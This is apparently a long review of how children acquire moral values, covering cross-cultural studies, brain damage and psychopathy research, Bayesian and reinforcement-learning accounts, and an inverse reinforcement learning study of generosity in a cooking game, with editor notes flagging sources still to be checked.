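Children differ most sharply from adults in how they value animals. When American five- to nine-year-olds had to choose, they tended to save two dogs over one person, whereas adults saved one person over a hundred dogs. Children valued pigs a little less than dogs but still tended to save ten pigs over one person. Researchers have found similar results in Poland and Spain. Children are also less likely than adults to classify farm animals as food, and more likely to think it wrong to harm animals to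 eat them.

A five-year-old who says that everyone must help may not have thought about strangers. Small children find it hard to consider several things at once, so she may have noticed only that someone was hurt. In that case she applies the duty to everyone because she hasn't yet separated strangers from other people, not because she considered strangers and decided to include them. But her reasons concern the other person's need, so she isn't just agreeing with whatever the interviewer asks.

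The older American children still cared about strangers. They thought that someone who helped a stranger was nicer than someone who helped a friend, while younger children saw no difference. But the older children had a narrower idea of what people are obliged to do. A child can also say that others must help without giving up anything, and Marshall and colleagues concede that studies of actual helping and sharing have found evidence in both directions.

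Even so, the five-country study makes it hard to believe that concern simply widens as children learn to reason. Ten-year-olds in Germany and Uganda can both reason well, but they disagree about strangers. Marshall and colleagues suggest that children in individualistic societies learn from parents, teachers and other children that people are free to choose whom they help. They also suggest that children's views can narrow without teaching, as they grow up and realise that time and money are limited and that helping one person can mean not helping another. But children everywhere can learn this, so it can't easily explain why older children in Uganda moved the other way.

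Communities can therefore teach children whom to leave out as well as whom to care about. Adults who serve pork at dinner and treat the family dog as a companion show a child that the two animals count differently, even if they never say so. The selfish video is more direct evidence that such teaching can work, since children shared less after a local adult told them that keeping both tokens was right. Its effect was smaller and less consistent than the generous message's, perhaps because few children in some places were sharing anyway.

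The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry urges researchers to test explanations of how children acquire different moral views. Researchers can't randomly assign children to grow up in Germany or Uganda, but one practical test would be to vary what children hear. A local adult could tell some children that strangers have to help each other and tell others that people may choose whether to help. The researchers could return months later to see what the children say and whom they help.

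<!-- Note for the editor: Jean Briggs on Inuit teasing dramas, Heidi Fung on shame in Taiwanese families and Barbara Rogoff on observing and pitching in are missing from this section, although the remit asks for them. The researcher ran out of room before searching for any of the three, and the brief says that such details must be found and checked before use, so nothing about them has been written from memory. The passage on shared work and peer teaching rests on Zeidler and colleagues alone; the well and mixed-age examples in it are illustrations, not findings. -->

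## Clinical and laboratory evidence on emotion and the body

The children in all these communities had feelings, bodies that could be hurt and other people to play with, so comparing them can't show whether moral learning depends on any of these things. Better evidence comes from people who have lacked one of these things since early life, and from experiments that briefly change what someone feels or does.

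The results bear on three claims:

- Moral learning needs emotion. A child whom nobody's distress or anger ever moved would not come to care about harming people.
- It needs feelings that arise from the body, such as pain, nausea or a pounding heart. This claim is stronger, because an emotion might be an evaluation that the brain can make without any signal from the body.
- It needs physical interaction with other people, such as being held or playing together.

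The three claims are easy to confuse because the things they describe usually happen together. When a boy grabs a girl's truck, her crying upsets him, his stomach may tighten, and she pulls back on the truck. But a patient who feels no guilt is evidence only about the first claim, about emotion, unless researchers can also show that the guilt is absent because a bodily feeling is missing.

### Brain damage before the rules are learned

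Adults with damage to certain parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, may make disastrous decisions and treat people badly, even when they have normal intelligence and know the rules they are breaking. In 1999, Steven Anderson, Antonio Damasio and colleagues at the University of Iowa described two adults who had similar damage as infants, before they could have learned many rules.

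The first patient was a 20-year-old woman. A vehicle had run over her when she was 15 months old. She seemed to recover within days, but by age three she barely responded to punishment. As a teenager she stole from her family and other children, lied constantly and assaulted people. When she had a baby, she was dangerously insensitive to its needs. The second patient was a 23-year-old man. Surgeons had removed a tumour from the right frontal part of his brain when he was three months old. He had milder problems as a child, but after leaving school he turned to petty theft, threats and occasional assaults. Neither patient showed guilt.

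Their upbringing is unlikely to be the cause. Both grew up in stable homes with college-educated parents, and their siblings behaved normally.

When Anderson's team gave both patients Kohlberg's dilemmas, the patients reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, which is the preconventional level. People injured as adults can usually still explain what is right when asked in a laboratory. The Iowa team had studied more than 25 such people, who generally did not steal or attack anyone and harmed themselves more often than they harmed others.

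The team proposed that people injured as adults had already spent decades learning how to behave, while the two patients injured early in life may never have acquired this knowledge. If so, emotion matters most while a child is learning. The boy has to feel that the girl's tears and his mother's anger are bad outcomes, or he has no reason to act differently next time.

Two patients make a very small sample. An earlier report on two adults in Boston also described moral development that had stopped at an immature stage. A later Iowa comparison found social impairments after early prefrontal damage but not after childhood damage elsewhere in the brain. However, the outcomes varied.

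A more serious problem is that the injuries affected more than emotion. Neither patient learned normally from repeated attempts at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and the woman also had trouble using feedback in a card-sorting task. Neither task involves harm to anyone. The patients also had some emotions, including anger. Perhaps they lacked a general ability to learn from good and bad outcomes, such as another child crying.

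### Self-interest and the age at injury

Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014), in *Arrested development*, studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the prefrontal cortex. According to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014), patients injured at 16 or younger answered yes or no to 50 questions about what they would do. In some scenarios, they could benefit by breaking a moral rule, for example by harming an annoying boss. In others, they could break a rule to protect someone, for example by lying to save people from injury.

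The patients injured early approved of the selfish acts more often than any other group. Those injured before the age of five approved most often, followed by those injured during their school years. People injured between 30 and 60 rarely approved, much like healthy participants. But when a lie would protect someone, the early patients nearly always approved of it, as the other groups did. Taber-Thomas's team concluded that the early patients appreciated other people's welfare but had trouble weighing it against their own interests, as the boy with the truck has to do.

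The link with age suggests that the region is important for learning, but *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* describes another hypothesis, that distant parts of the brain need this region to develop normally. If so, an early injury may disrupt much more of the brain than the damaged area visible on a scan. The questions were also hypothetical, and a person who says he would harm his boss may never do it.

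### How distress could teach a child to avoid harm

In the 1990s, the neuroscientist James Blair proposed a way emotion could teach morality. He noted that many social animals stop attacking when their opponent signals submission, and suggested that humans have a similar mechanism that responds to other people's distress.

Blair, Marsh and colleagues set out the original model in *Neuro-Cognitive Systems Involved in Morality*. In this model, a sad or frightened face attracts the observer's attention, arouses the body and activates the brain's basic response to threat, which usually makes the observer freeze. A child who repeatedly sees distress after grabbing a toy comes to associate the two, and eventually even the thought of grabbing is unpleasant. In Hoffman's account of guilt, a parent has to point out the link, but here the child can learn it from the victim's face.

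The model could explain how children answer Turiel's questions. Hitting hurts someone even when the teacher allows it, so the unpleasant association remains. Talking in class has no victim, and Blair's team think children judge it wrong because they expect it to make someone angry. If the teacher permits talking, they no longer expect anger. The team cite a 1985 experiment by Judith Smetana that used a made-up word. Participants treated "doing dool" as a moral offence when they heard that it had made another person cry, and as a breach of convention when they heard that the teacher had told off the person who did it.

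Nichols objected that many distressing things are not morally wrong. An earthquake causes great suffering, but nobody considers it morally wrong. People must therefore rely on something besides an aversion to distress to distinguish an assault from an earthquake, and the obvious candidate is an understanding of what people intend. Blair and colleagues do say that understanding other minds is critical to many kinds of moral reasoning, though not to the basic aversion.

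Blair (2007), in *The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy*, assigns these steps to parts of the brain. The amygdala learns to associate a harmful act with the victim's distress. It passes this expectation of distress to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which uses it to guide the person away from the act. This would fit the Iowa patients, whose damage was in this second region.

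### Do psychopaths know what is wrong?

Psychopathy is a developmental disorder that combines reduced guilt and empathy with antisocial behaviour. It is a useful test of Blair's model because psychopaths have no general difficulty with reasoning. According to Blair, their bodies react less than other people's when they see someone in distress, and they are worse at recognising sad and fearful faces. His early studies also found that they distinguished less between moral and conventional offences.

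As Neil Levy notes in *Psychopaths and blame* (2014), the psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to say that every offence, including breaches of convention, was wrong whatever the authorities said. The direction of this mistake is unexpected. If psychopaths don't care about victims, one might expect them to say that hitting is fine once the teacher allows it. Blair's participants were offenders, and some may have condemned everything to make a good impression.

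In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to limit strategic answers by giving 109 prisoners a forced-choice version of the task. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he distinguished the two kinds of offence, but some individual features of psychopathy did, and so did IQ. The team concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

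Research with other tests has produced similar results. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and at 0.10 with less mature reasoning on tests derived from Kohlberg's. Both correlations are small, although doctors once described people with psychopathy as morally insane.

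However, these tests may be poorly suited to the question. Dilemmas about runaway trains mostly concern physical injury and abstract principles, while Blair's model is about distress. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports three studies that examined fear and physical harm separately. People with more psychopathic traits differed from others in how they judged causing fear, but their judgements about physical harm were nearly normal. This is closer to what Blair would predict.

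A person can also know that society condemns an act without objecting to it himself. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an American online study that asked some participants whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both judgments. In 2010, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged dilemmas much as other people did, and argued that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reaches a similar conclusion.

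The evidence that people need emotion to care about morality is stronger than the evidence that they need it to know what is moral. Even the stronger evidence comes from people whose emotional responses are weaker than usual, not absent. Most of it also comes from adults, so it can't show how they learned what they know.

It is also unclear where the emotional differences come from. Blair cited a study of about 3,500 pairs of twins in which genes accounted for 67% of the differences in callous-unemotional traits at ages seven and nine. He doubted that abuse or neglect was the root cause, because early stress tends to make the amygdala more responsive to threats, and psychopaths show the opposite. But in the later Bucharest trial, foster care reduced these traits in boys, so upbringing probably contributes more than he thought.

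### Autism and the difference between reading feelings and caring

Autism can make it hard to work out what other people are thinking, and Blair used this to study understanding other people separately from caring about them. In 1996, he reported that autistic children distinguish moral from conventional offences when asked questions like Turiel's. They do so even though many have trouble with executive function, the abilities people use to plan and control their attention.

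Autistic people have more difficulty with social rules that depend on what someone else believes. In a story by the researcher Margaret Dewey, a person in a park hears a stranger's baby cry and looks inside its nappy in case something has hurt it. Most people find this very inappropriate because they imagine the parent returning and suspecting that the person means harm. Autistic people often don't see the problem, and Blair and colleagues think this is because they don't picture the parent's mistaken belief. Since the person in the story is trying to help, someone who doesn't see the problem may still care a great deal about babies.

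Psychopaths show something closer to the opposite pattern. Blair reports that they can judge a person's state of mind from the eyes as well as anyone, although other people's distress affects them less. Hume and Adam Smith treated working out what someone feels and being moved by it as parts of one process, sympathy, but the clinical evidence suggests that people can have trouble with either one and still be capable of the other.

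The contrast is imperfect because psychopaths are also worse at recognising some emotions. Autistic children usually recognise facial expressions normally, but only in studies that compare them with children of the same mental age. Interviews about hitting and talking in class don't directly measure concern, because an autistic child might answer correctly by reasoning from a rule that people shouldn't hurt each other. Blair considers this explanation unlikely because the children have problems with executive function, but a child who finds planning difficult may still manage such a short inference.

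### Does the body have to send a signal?

Damasio's somatic (bodily) marker hypothesis is the best-known version of the second claim. Suppose that grabbing a toy ends badly and leaves the boy tense and sweating. According to the hypothesis, his brain links that bodily state with the situation. When he later considers grabbing another toy, some of that state returns and marks the option as bad. The marker can draw his attention to the likely consequences, and may influence his choice without his noticing.

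Anderson's team used a gambling game to test this in their two patients. Players choose cards from several decks, and the decks with the largest immediate rewards lead to greater losses in the long run. Healthy players learn to avoid the bad decks, and they begin to sweat slightly before making a risky choice. The two patients kept choosing the bad decks and never developed this anticipatory sweating, although they sweated normally at a sudden loud noise.

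This fits the hypothesis, but the sweating may be a result of learning rather than a cause. Once the brain has learned that a deck is dangerous, it could make the player sweat and also make them hesitate, even if no signal returned from the skin. To test whether the body's signals matter, researchers need people with healthy brains who receive little or no feedback from their bodies. The Iowa patients had damaged brains but bodies that could still react, so their results support the first claim, about emotion, and leave the second open.

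A card game is also very different from a moral situation, because only the player loses by choosing badly. Two people might be equally good at avoiding their own losses but differ greatly in how much they mind causing losses to others.

### People who have never felt pain

People born unable to feel pain have no memories of it, but a 2006 study by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues found that a group of them could still judge how much pain others were in. This complicates the intuitive idea that children understand other people's pain by remembering their own, as Turiel's imagined girl does when she sees a child fall from a swing. A similar idea lies behind proposals for robots that can be harmed.

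They presumably learned this from faces, cries and what people told them, much as a person who has never given birth can know that labour hurts. The finding is strong evidence that people can recognise pain in others without having felt it themselves. It is weaker evidence that they can care about that pain without having felt it, because someone could estimate another person's pain accurately and not mind it. These people also had other bodily feelings to draw on, since a child who can't feel a cut may know very well what it is like to be hungry, frightened or sick.

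### Disgust and clean hands

Disgust is a bodily emotion, and Blair suggests that children could learn a different kind of morality through it. A child who sees adults grimace at a particular sexual act, for example, might come to find it revolting, much as people learn to avoid a food that made them ill. Psychopaths usually process disgust normally, so this part of their morality may be intact, but Blair notes that researchers have not yet shown this.

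Psychologists have tried to show more directly that bodily feelings affect moral judgement. In a typical experiment, adults encounter something disgusting but irrelevant, such as a bad smell, and then judge other people's misdeeds. Some early experiments found that disgust made people judge more harshly. Others found that washing, or reading words about cleanliness, made people more lenient.

A 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found little evidence that disgust unrelated to the act being judged makes moral judgements harsher, and other researchers have failed to replicate several prominent disgust and cleansing experiments. These experiments are therefore not good evidence that morality depends on the body. But they were never a strong test of moral learning, because an adult who judges theft the same way with or without a bad smell in the room may still have learned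 as a child, partly through bodily feelings, that theft is wrong.

### Moving together

Laura Cirelli and colleagues (2014) had 14-month-olds bounce to music while facing an adult who was also bouncing. Infants who had bounced in time with the adult were more likely to help her afterwards, for example by handing back something she had dropped, than infants who had bounced out of time.

Because the experimenters controlled the bouncing, this is better evidence of a cause than most studies of parents and children can provide. It shows that moving together can make an infant more helpful for a short time, perhaps because the infant likes the adult more or sees her as a companion. But infants the same age also help people they have never bounced with, so synchrony isn't necessary for helping. Helping a favourite adult also doesn't show that a toddler has become concerned for people in general.

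Ruth Feldman has studied a longer-lasting kind of synchrony, in which a mother and baby match each other's gaze, sounds and expressions. She followed children for years and found that those who had been more synchronized with their mothers as infants later scored higher on measures of empathy and moral understanding. Her finding resembles Kochanska's on responsive relationships, and Harris's points about shared genes and children's effects on their parents apply to it too.

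The Bucharest trial avoids those problems, but foster care changed almost everything in a child's life. The children gained more physical contact, but also conversation, toys and one consistent adult, so the trial can't show which of these helped. Moral habituation also normally involves the body, since a child practises sharing by handing things over, but no study has compared it with practice that needs no physical contact.

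Physical interaction is not enough by itself for children to acquire moral values. The two Iowa patients grew up with attentive parents and with brothers or sisters who turned out well, and they presumably had as many cuddles and fights over toys as other children.

### How far each claim is supported

The claim about emotion has the most support when it is about whether children care about moral values. Studies of early brain damage and psychopathy, and Kochanska's work on fearful children, suggest that children who react weakly to distress or disapproval are harder to teach. The evidence doesn't show that they can't learn what other people consider wrong, and Aharoni's study of prisoners suggests that many can.

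The claim about bodily feeling is unproven. Feeling pain, the clearest case, is not necessary for judging other people's pain, and the gambling experiments can't separate the body's signals from the brain's own evaluation. The decisive evidence would come from people with otherwise healthy brains who had received little feedback from their bodies since infancy, but very few people fit that description.

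Physical interaction seems to help, at least briefly, but nobody has shown that it is necessary. Every child who survives infancy has had some, so researchers can only compare children who have had more with children who have had less. Testing whether it is necessary would require a child who could talk with people but never touch or play with them.

<!-- Note for the editor: no page was supplied for Danziger and colleagues (2006), Cirelli and colleagues (2014), Feldman's follow-ups, Landy and Goodwin (2015) or the failed disgust and cleansing replications. The sentences on them rest on the remit's one-line summaries and general knowledge, give no samples or effect sizes, and need checking against the papers before publication. No source on critics of the somatic marker hypothesis was supplied either, so the objections are argued from the design of the gambling experiment and attributed to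 nobody. -->

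## Computer models and AI systems that learn moral rules from people

A computer program is easier to study than a child because researchers choose what it starts with and which examples it receives, and they can run it again with one thing changed. Nobody has a full record of what a child was born with or has seen and heard.

If a program learns from a few examples to treat breaking a toy differently from letting a toy get broken, its learning method is sufficient to pick up that distinction. This matters if someone has claimed that no ordinary learner could do so from so little evidence. The result is evidence about children only if children given the same examples draw the same conclusions and, preferably, make the same mistakes.

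### The argument that children hear too little

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language unless they are born with part of it. The legal scholar John Mikhail and the philosopher Susan Dwyer make the same argument about morality.

Mikhail relies partly on two imaginary cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, a bystander can pull a switch that sends the trolley onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In the second, he can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people think he may pull the switch but not push the man, although one person dies instead of five either way.

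In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail proposes that people are intuitive lawyers who apply two legal rules without being able to state them. One forbids intentional battery, which roughly means harmful contact with someone who hasn't agreed to it. The other, the principle of double effect, sometimes permits a harm that is a side effect of doing good, but not a harm that is the means of doing it. The man on the footbridge is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death on the sidetrack is a side effect, because pulling the switch would have saved the five even if the sidetrack had been empty.

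Judging in this way requires keeping track of ends, means and side effects, which few parents explain to a small child. *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023) cites Jennifer Wright and Karen Bartsch's analysis of family conversations, in which parents rarely taught moral rules explicitly and mostly just said "no!" or "don't!". Yet children as young as three have a subtle understanding of rules. Mikhail concludes that humans have an innate moral faculty. He rejects the reply that children only have to learn simple commands such as "share your toys" or "don't hit other children", arguing in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008) that even young children's moral competence is much more complex.

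Dwyer (2006) adds an explanation of why communities differ. In her version, children are born with moral principles that have adjustable settings, which their surroundings fix. Some linguists think that children learn the word order of their language in a similar way.

The argument depends on how much a learner can infer from a few examples. If children can draw strong conclusions from little evidence, parents who mostly say "don't!" may be telling them more than it seems.

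### Learning from what adults never mention

Shaun Nichols now thinks that children can learn such distinctions by unconscious statistical reasoning. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) bases this account on Bayesian learning, in which a learner compares several hypotheses and becomes more confident in those that made the evidence more likely.

According to the size principle, when several hypotheses fit the evidence and one lies inside another, the smallest is the most probable. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates this with a friend who owns dice with six to ten sides. She picks one at random, rolls it 12 times and never gets more than a five. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the six-sided die is about 460 times more likely to have done so than the ten-sided one.

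A boy whose mother tells him off when toys get broken might infer a narrow rule, that he must not break toys, or a wide one, that he must not let toys get broken. Suppose the narrow rule covers four kinds of case: throwing a toy, stamping on it, bending it and pulling it apart. The wide rule covers those and four more, such as leaving a toy in the rain or failing to stop his baby brother from chewing it.

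His mother tells him off five times, each time for something he did to a toy himself. If each kind of case a rule covers is equally likely to come up, the chance of getting exactly those five examples is:

- under the narrow rule, (1/4)⁵, or 1 in 1,024
- under the wide rule, (1/8)⁵, or 1 in 32,768

The evidence therefore favours the narrow rule by 32 to 1, although nobody has told the boy that letting things happen is allowed. If he first thought the wide rule four times as likely as the narrow one, he would still come to favour the narrow one by 8 to 1. A single telling-off for leaving a toy in the rain would rule out the narrow rule, because that rule doesn't cover it.

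The same reasoning could produce the principle of double effect. In May's example, a pupil might intentionally make a classmate cry to create a diversion, or set off the fire alarm, foreseeing but not intending that she will cry. The harms people intend are a subset of the harms they foresee, so a child who hears adults condemn only intended harms has reason to infer the narrower rule, which forbids only those.

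### What the Bayesian learner takes for granted

The boy in the example has both rules in mind before his mother says anything. He can tell doing from allowing, and he knows that she is enforcing a rule. Statistics help him choose between the rules but don't explain where he got them. Mikhail could reply that this only moves the innate part into the list of hypotheses. Nichols's side can answer that children need ideas such as "on purpose" and "by accident" to understand any action, including a dropped clothes peg. This is a good answer for doing and allowing, but it is less clear that a three-year-old can separate a means from a side effect, which the doctrine of double effect requires.

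The calculation also assumes that the examples are a fair sample of what the rule covers. In *Learning Moral Rules* (2018), the philosopher Theresa Lopez, one of Nichols's co-authors, explains that a learner expects examples to be random and representative, so a wide rule that produced only narrow examples would be a suspicious coincidence. But parents may not choose examples this way. Suppose the mother wants toys kept safe from every danger but happens to notice only when one snaps in her son's hands. She would then tell him off for the same five things whichever rule she had in mind, and the odds would stay at 1 to 1.

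Some evidence suggests that children reason like this about words. Lopez describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds heard a made-up word for one Dalmatian and took it to mean dogs in general. When they heard it for three Dalmatians, they took it to mean only Dalmatians. Much of the evidence about rules comes from adults. The blog post *Learning social rules* (2016) describes a study by Nichols in which participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule by causing some outcome. The participants applied the rule to other people who caused such outcomes, but not to people who failed to prevent them.

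*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that people inferred the narrow rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing the outcome. The size principle alone can't explain such a strong result, since one telling-off in the toy example would favour the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. A nativist could say that people are born expecting rules to be about actions. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation from the rules they already know, most of which are about actions. Similarly, someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found each bag to be all one colour needs to see only one marble from the eleventh to guess the rest. Adults have had decades to form such an expectation, though, so an experiment with adults can't show which explanation is right.

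Partington and colleagues tested how 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight decide whom a rule applies to. Participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule in a world with two unfamiliar groups. Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds used the pattern of examples to judge whether the rule was for one group or both. Five- and six-year-olds mostly said it applied to both, whatever the pattern. Overall, participants chose the rule covering both groups more often than an unbiased Bayesian program would have.

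These results are a problem for the view that children are tribal by default, and they fit the finding that young children in five countries say even strangers have to help. They are also a problem for the Bayesian account of early moral learning. If most five-year-olds don't use such evidence to work out whom a rule covers, it is hard to be confident that three-year-olds use it to distinguish means from side effects. But the task may have been too difficult for the younger children, whose own explanations did show some sensitivity to the evidence.

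May points out that many everyday rules are wide, since people also wrong each other through unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols can accommodate such rules if children hear enough examples of them. May's more serious criticism is that the learner's evidence is what adults treat as a violation, and adults can be wrong. For instance, he thinks many Americans who became more accepting of gay people did so because they already loved a gay friend or relative and noticed an inconsistency in their own views. A program that only counts violations would not have detected that inconsistency.

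In *Rational rules* (2021), Nichols extends the approach to other features of morality, including the difference between moral rules and conventions, which Turiel also tried to capture in his interviews. As May explains it, children use agreement among other people as evidence. A girl in Australia may think that July is a winter month everywhere until she sees films in which it is hot, and then realise that the season depends on where you are. In the same way, children might conclude that rules about pyjamas are local because people disagree about them, and that stealing is wrong everywhere because nearly everybody says so.

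The Bayesian reply refutes the claim that children could not learn these distinctions without innate moral rules, but it doesn't show that children have no such rules. Mikhail and Nichols have since worked together on *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules* (Stegall, Mikhail and Nichols, 2023), which examines the related question of how adults and children decide what is allowed when nobody has mentioned a rule. Neither the Bayesian account nor the innate-rules account explains why a child who has worked out what a rule covers would mind breaking it.

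### Habits and foreseen outcomes

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to seek rewards and avoid penalties. Researchers distinguish two kinds. In model-free learning, which resembles habit, the program assigns a value directly to an action based on how that action turned out before. In model-based learning, which resembles planning, it uses a model of the world to predict what an action will lead to and then values the result.

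Habit learning uses a short formula, which appears in Lockwood, van den Bos and Dreher (2025), *Moral Learning and Decision-Making Across the Lifespan*:

new value = old value + α × (outcome − old value)

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose grabbing a truck starts with a value of 0, a telling-off counts as −10, and α is 0.5. After one telling-off, grabbing is worth −5. After two it is worth −7.5, and after three −8.75. The boy now avoids grabbing without thinking about what will happen. A planner would instead avoid grabbing by predicting that the girl will cry and disliking that outcome.

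Cushman (2013) argues that this distinction explains moral judgements better than the usual contrast between emotion and reason. Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge has to process information about who is touching whom and why. Someone who would push him has to care about the five people, not just know that five is more than one. Both responses therefore involve thought and feeling, and Cushman thinks they differ in what people value. Ayars (2016) likewise describes the conflict as one between the good of saving five lives and the badness of the push itself.

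In an experiment by Cushman and colleagues, adults performed pretend attacks, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched somebody else do the same things or made similar harmless movements. Nobody expected harm, and the watchers could imagine it just as easily, so the aversion seems to be to the action itself.

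In another set of studies, people rated how upset they would be to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife, or to see a footballer break his leg. Those who were more upset by the idea of the harmless stabbing were more likely to condemn sacrificing one person to save several, even when they judged these dilemmas two years later. Their distress at the injury predicted their judgements weakly or not at all, although it was related to a standard measure of empathic concern. A child may therefore need to acquire both a reluctance to do certain things and, separately, a concern about what happens to people. The experiments on babies' concern and helping are mostly about the second.

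Cushman's theory also offers an explanation of why people think poisoning someone is worse than withholding an antidote. Habits attach to actions, and withholding an antidote involves little action. The Bayesian account attributes the same judgement to the evidence children get about rules. The two explanations are compatible, since a child could infer a narrow rule and also come to dislike the acts that break it.

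Habit learning can't be the whole explanation of moral judgement. People learn to avoid many actions they don't consider wrong, such as touching a hot stove. There is also little evidence that people with different histories of reward and punishment end up with different moral judgements, which the theory implies they should. Children also condemn acts that nobody has punished them for. May reports Nichols's explanation that adults tell children most rules, which is easier and kinder than letting them find out by punishment.

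Turiel's interviews also show that habit alone can't explain why children still call hitting wrong when a teacher permits it. Teachers have told children off for talking in class too, and a habit doesn't change as soon as a teacher says something is allowed. Yet children readily accept that talking is fine with permission.

The balance between the two kinds of learning probably changes with age. According to Lockwood and colleagues, children rely more on habit, then increasingly use planning as they grow up. This might help explain why older children in the Boston sticker experiment came closer to giving what they said they should, though nobody has tested that.

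### Inferring what people care about

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the programmer decides what counts as a reward. The program looks for the policy, meaning a way of choosing actions, that brings the most reward over time. In a simplified form of the formula that Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *MoralityGym*, give, a policy is worth the average of:

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

R₀ is the reward for the first step, R₁ the reward for the next, and so on. γ is usually a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later counts as 8.1.

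Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a person wants from how they act. It assumes that the person is choosing well by some unknown standard, and searches for rewards under which the best policy would produce the same behaviour. A program that had inferred what a cook wanted could still make the soup in a new kitchen, where copying the cook's movements would fail.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many different rewards can account for the same behaviour. A girl who hands over half her biscuit may want the other child to have it, or she may want praise from her father, or she may be full. Her behaviour would even be consistent with every outcome being worth nothing to her, since any action would then be as good as any other. Researchers therefore have to add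 some further principle for choosing among the possible rewards. Parents and psychologists have a similar problem with children, whose good behaviour rarely reveals its motive.

### A cooking game with two groups of players

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, used this method to test whether a program could learn a group's level of generosity. Research on food sharing among toddlers in Seattle partly inspired the work, and two of the researchers from that earlier work were on the team.

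Three hundred American adults, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each player had 60 seconds to cook and deliver onion soups. A second cook in the next kitchen had to walk much further for onions, and called for help when passing a counter between the two kitchens. The player could leave an onion there, but lost time by doing so. The players didn't know that the second cook was a computer program.

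In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The players then swapped sides, and a program either helped them or didn't. Those who got help shared more in the last round than in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. The program's example influenced these adults much as a generous parent's example influenced the Indian children who shared sweets.

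The researchers trained a separate program, which they call an agent, on each group's first round. An agent began with arbitrary rewards, worked out the best way to play for those rewards, and compared the result with what people had done. Where people had been in a situation more often than the agent expected to be, the training raised the reward for that situation. Where they had been in it less often, the training lowered the reward. In symbols, the correction was

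μ − E[μ′]

where μ is how often people were in a situation and E[μ′] is how often the agent expected to be in it. Repeating this many times brought the agent's play closer to theirs.

The agents' learned rewards reflected the difference between the groups. Both agents learned to value onions in their own pot, but the agent trained on Latino players learned a higher reward for the other cook having an onion. Relative to a reward of 1 for having onions itself, this agent learned a reward of 0.27 for the other cook having one, compared with 0.08 for the agent trained on White players.

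The team then moved the agents to six new kitchens without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same in one. The agent trained on Latino players preferred sharing more strongly in all six. In a final test without cooking, the agents had an income and regular expenses, and at each step could keep their money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The agent trained on Latino players again gave more often. Both agents tended to give more when they had plenty and the poorer agent had run out.

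The transfer to money is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers specified by hand that money in the new game corresponded to onions in the old one, and carried over the values of 0.27 and 0.08. With those values, the first agent was expected to give more. A large part of what a child has to learn is that a coin and an onion can both be things somebody needs, but here the researchers supplied that connection. They also chose in advance which features of the kitchen the agents could take into account.

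Oliveira and colleagues did not check whether the Latino and White players would differ in the donation game. They say that if the players did not differ, the agents would be culturally misaligned, misrepresenting the people they had learned from.

### How much the game says about children

Andrew Meltzoff, one of the researchers, said in a University of Washington statement that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". The experiment shows that a program can learn generosity, by one measure, through observation. It supports only a loose comparison with children, because every player was an adult and the agents never interacted with anyone who corrected them, thanked them or cried.

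Each agent also learned the average of a group whose members varied widely. The gap between the groups was 0.10 onions per soup, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals differ, was 0.21 among White players and 0.28 among Latino players. Many White players must have been more generous than the average Latino player, so an agent that treated its user as a typical member of either group would often be wrong. The groups also differed in more than background, since women made up 78% of the White players and 52% of the Latino players. Players earned the same money however much soup they made, so sharing lowered their score but not their pay.

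The method also learns what people do, which may not be what they think they ought to do. An agent that watched the youngest children in the Boston sticker experiment could learn how little they gave, but not that they thought they should give more. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that if people discriminate, an agent can learn to discriminate too.

Real choices usually involve more than one value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give each value its own reward and then estimate how much weight a person puts on each. They tried this with simulated firefighters and with drivers on a road network based on Shanghai's. In the road network, the values were hard to separate because they tended to go together. If the safest road is also the fastest, a driver who takes it reveals little about whether she cares about safety or speed.

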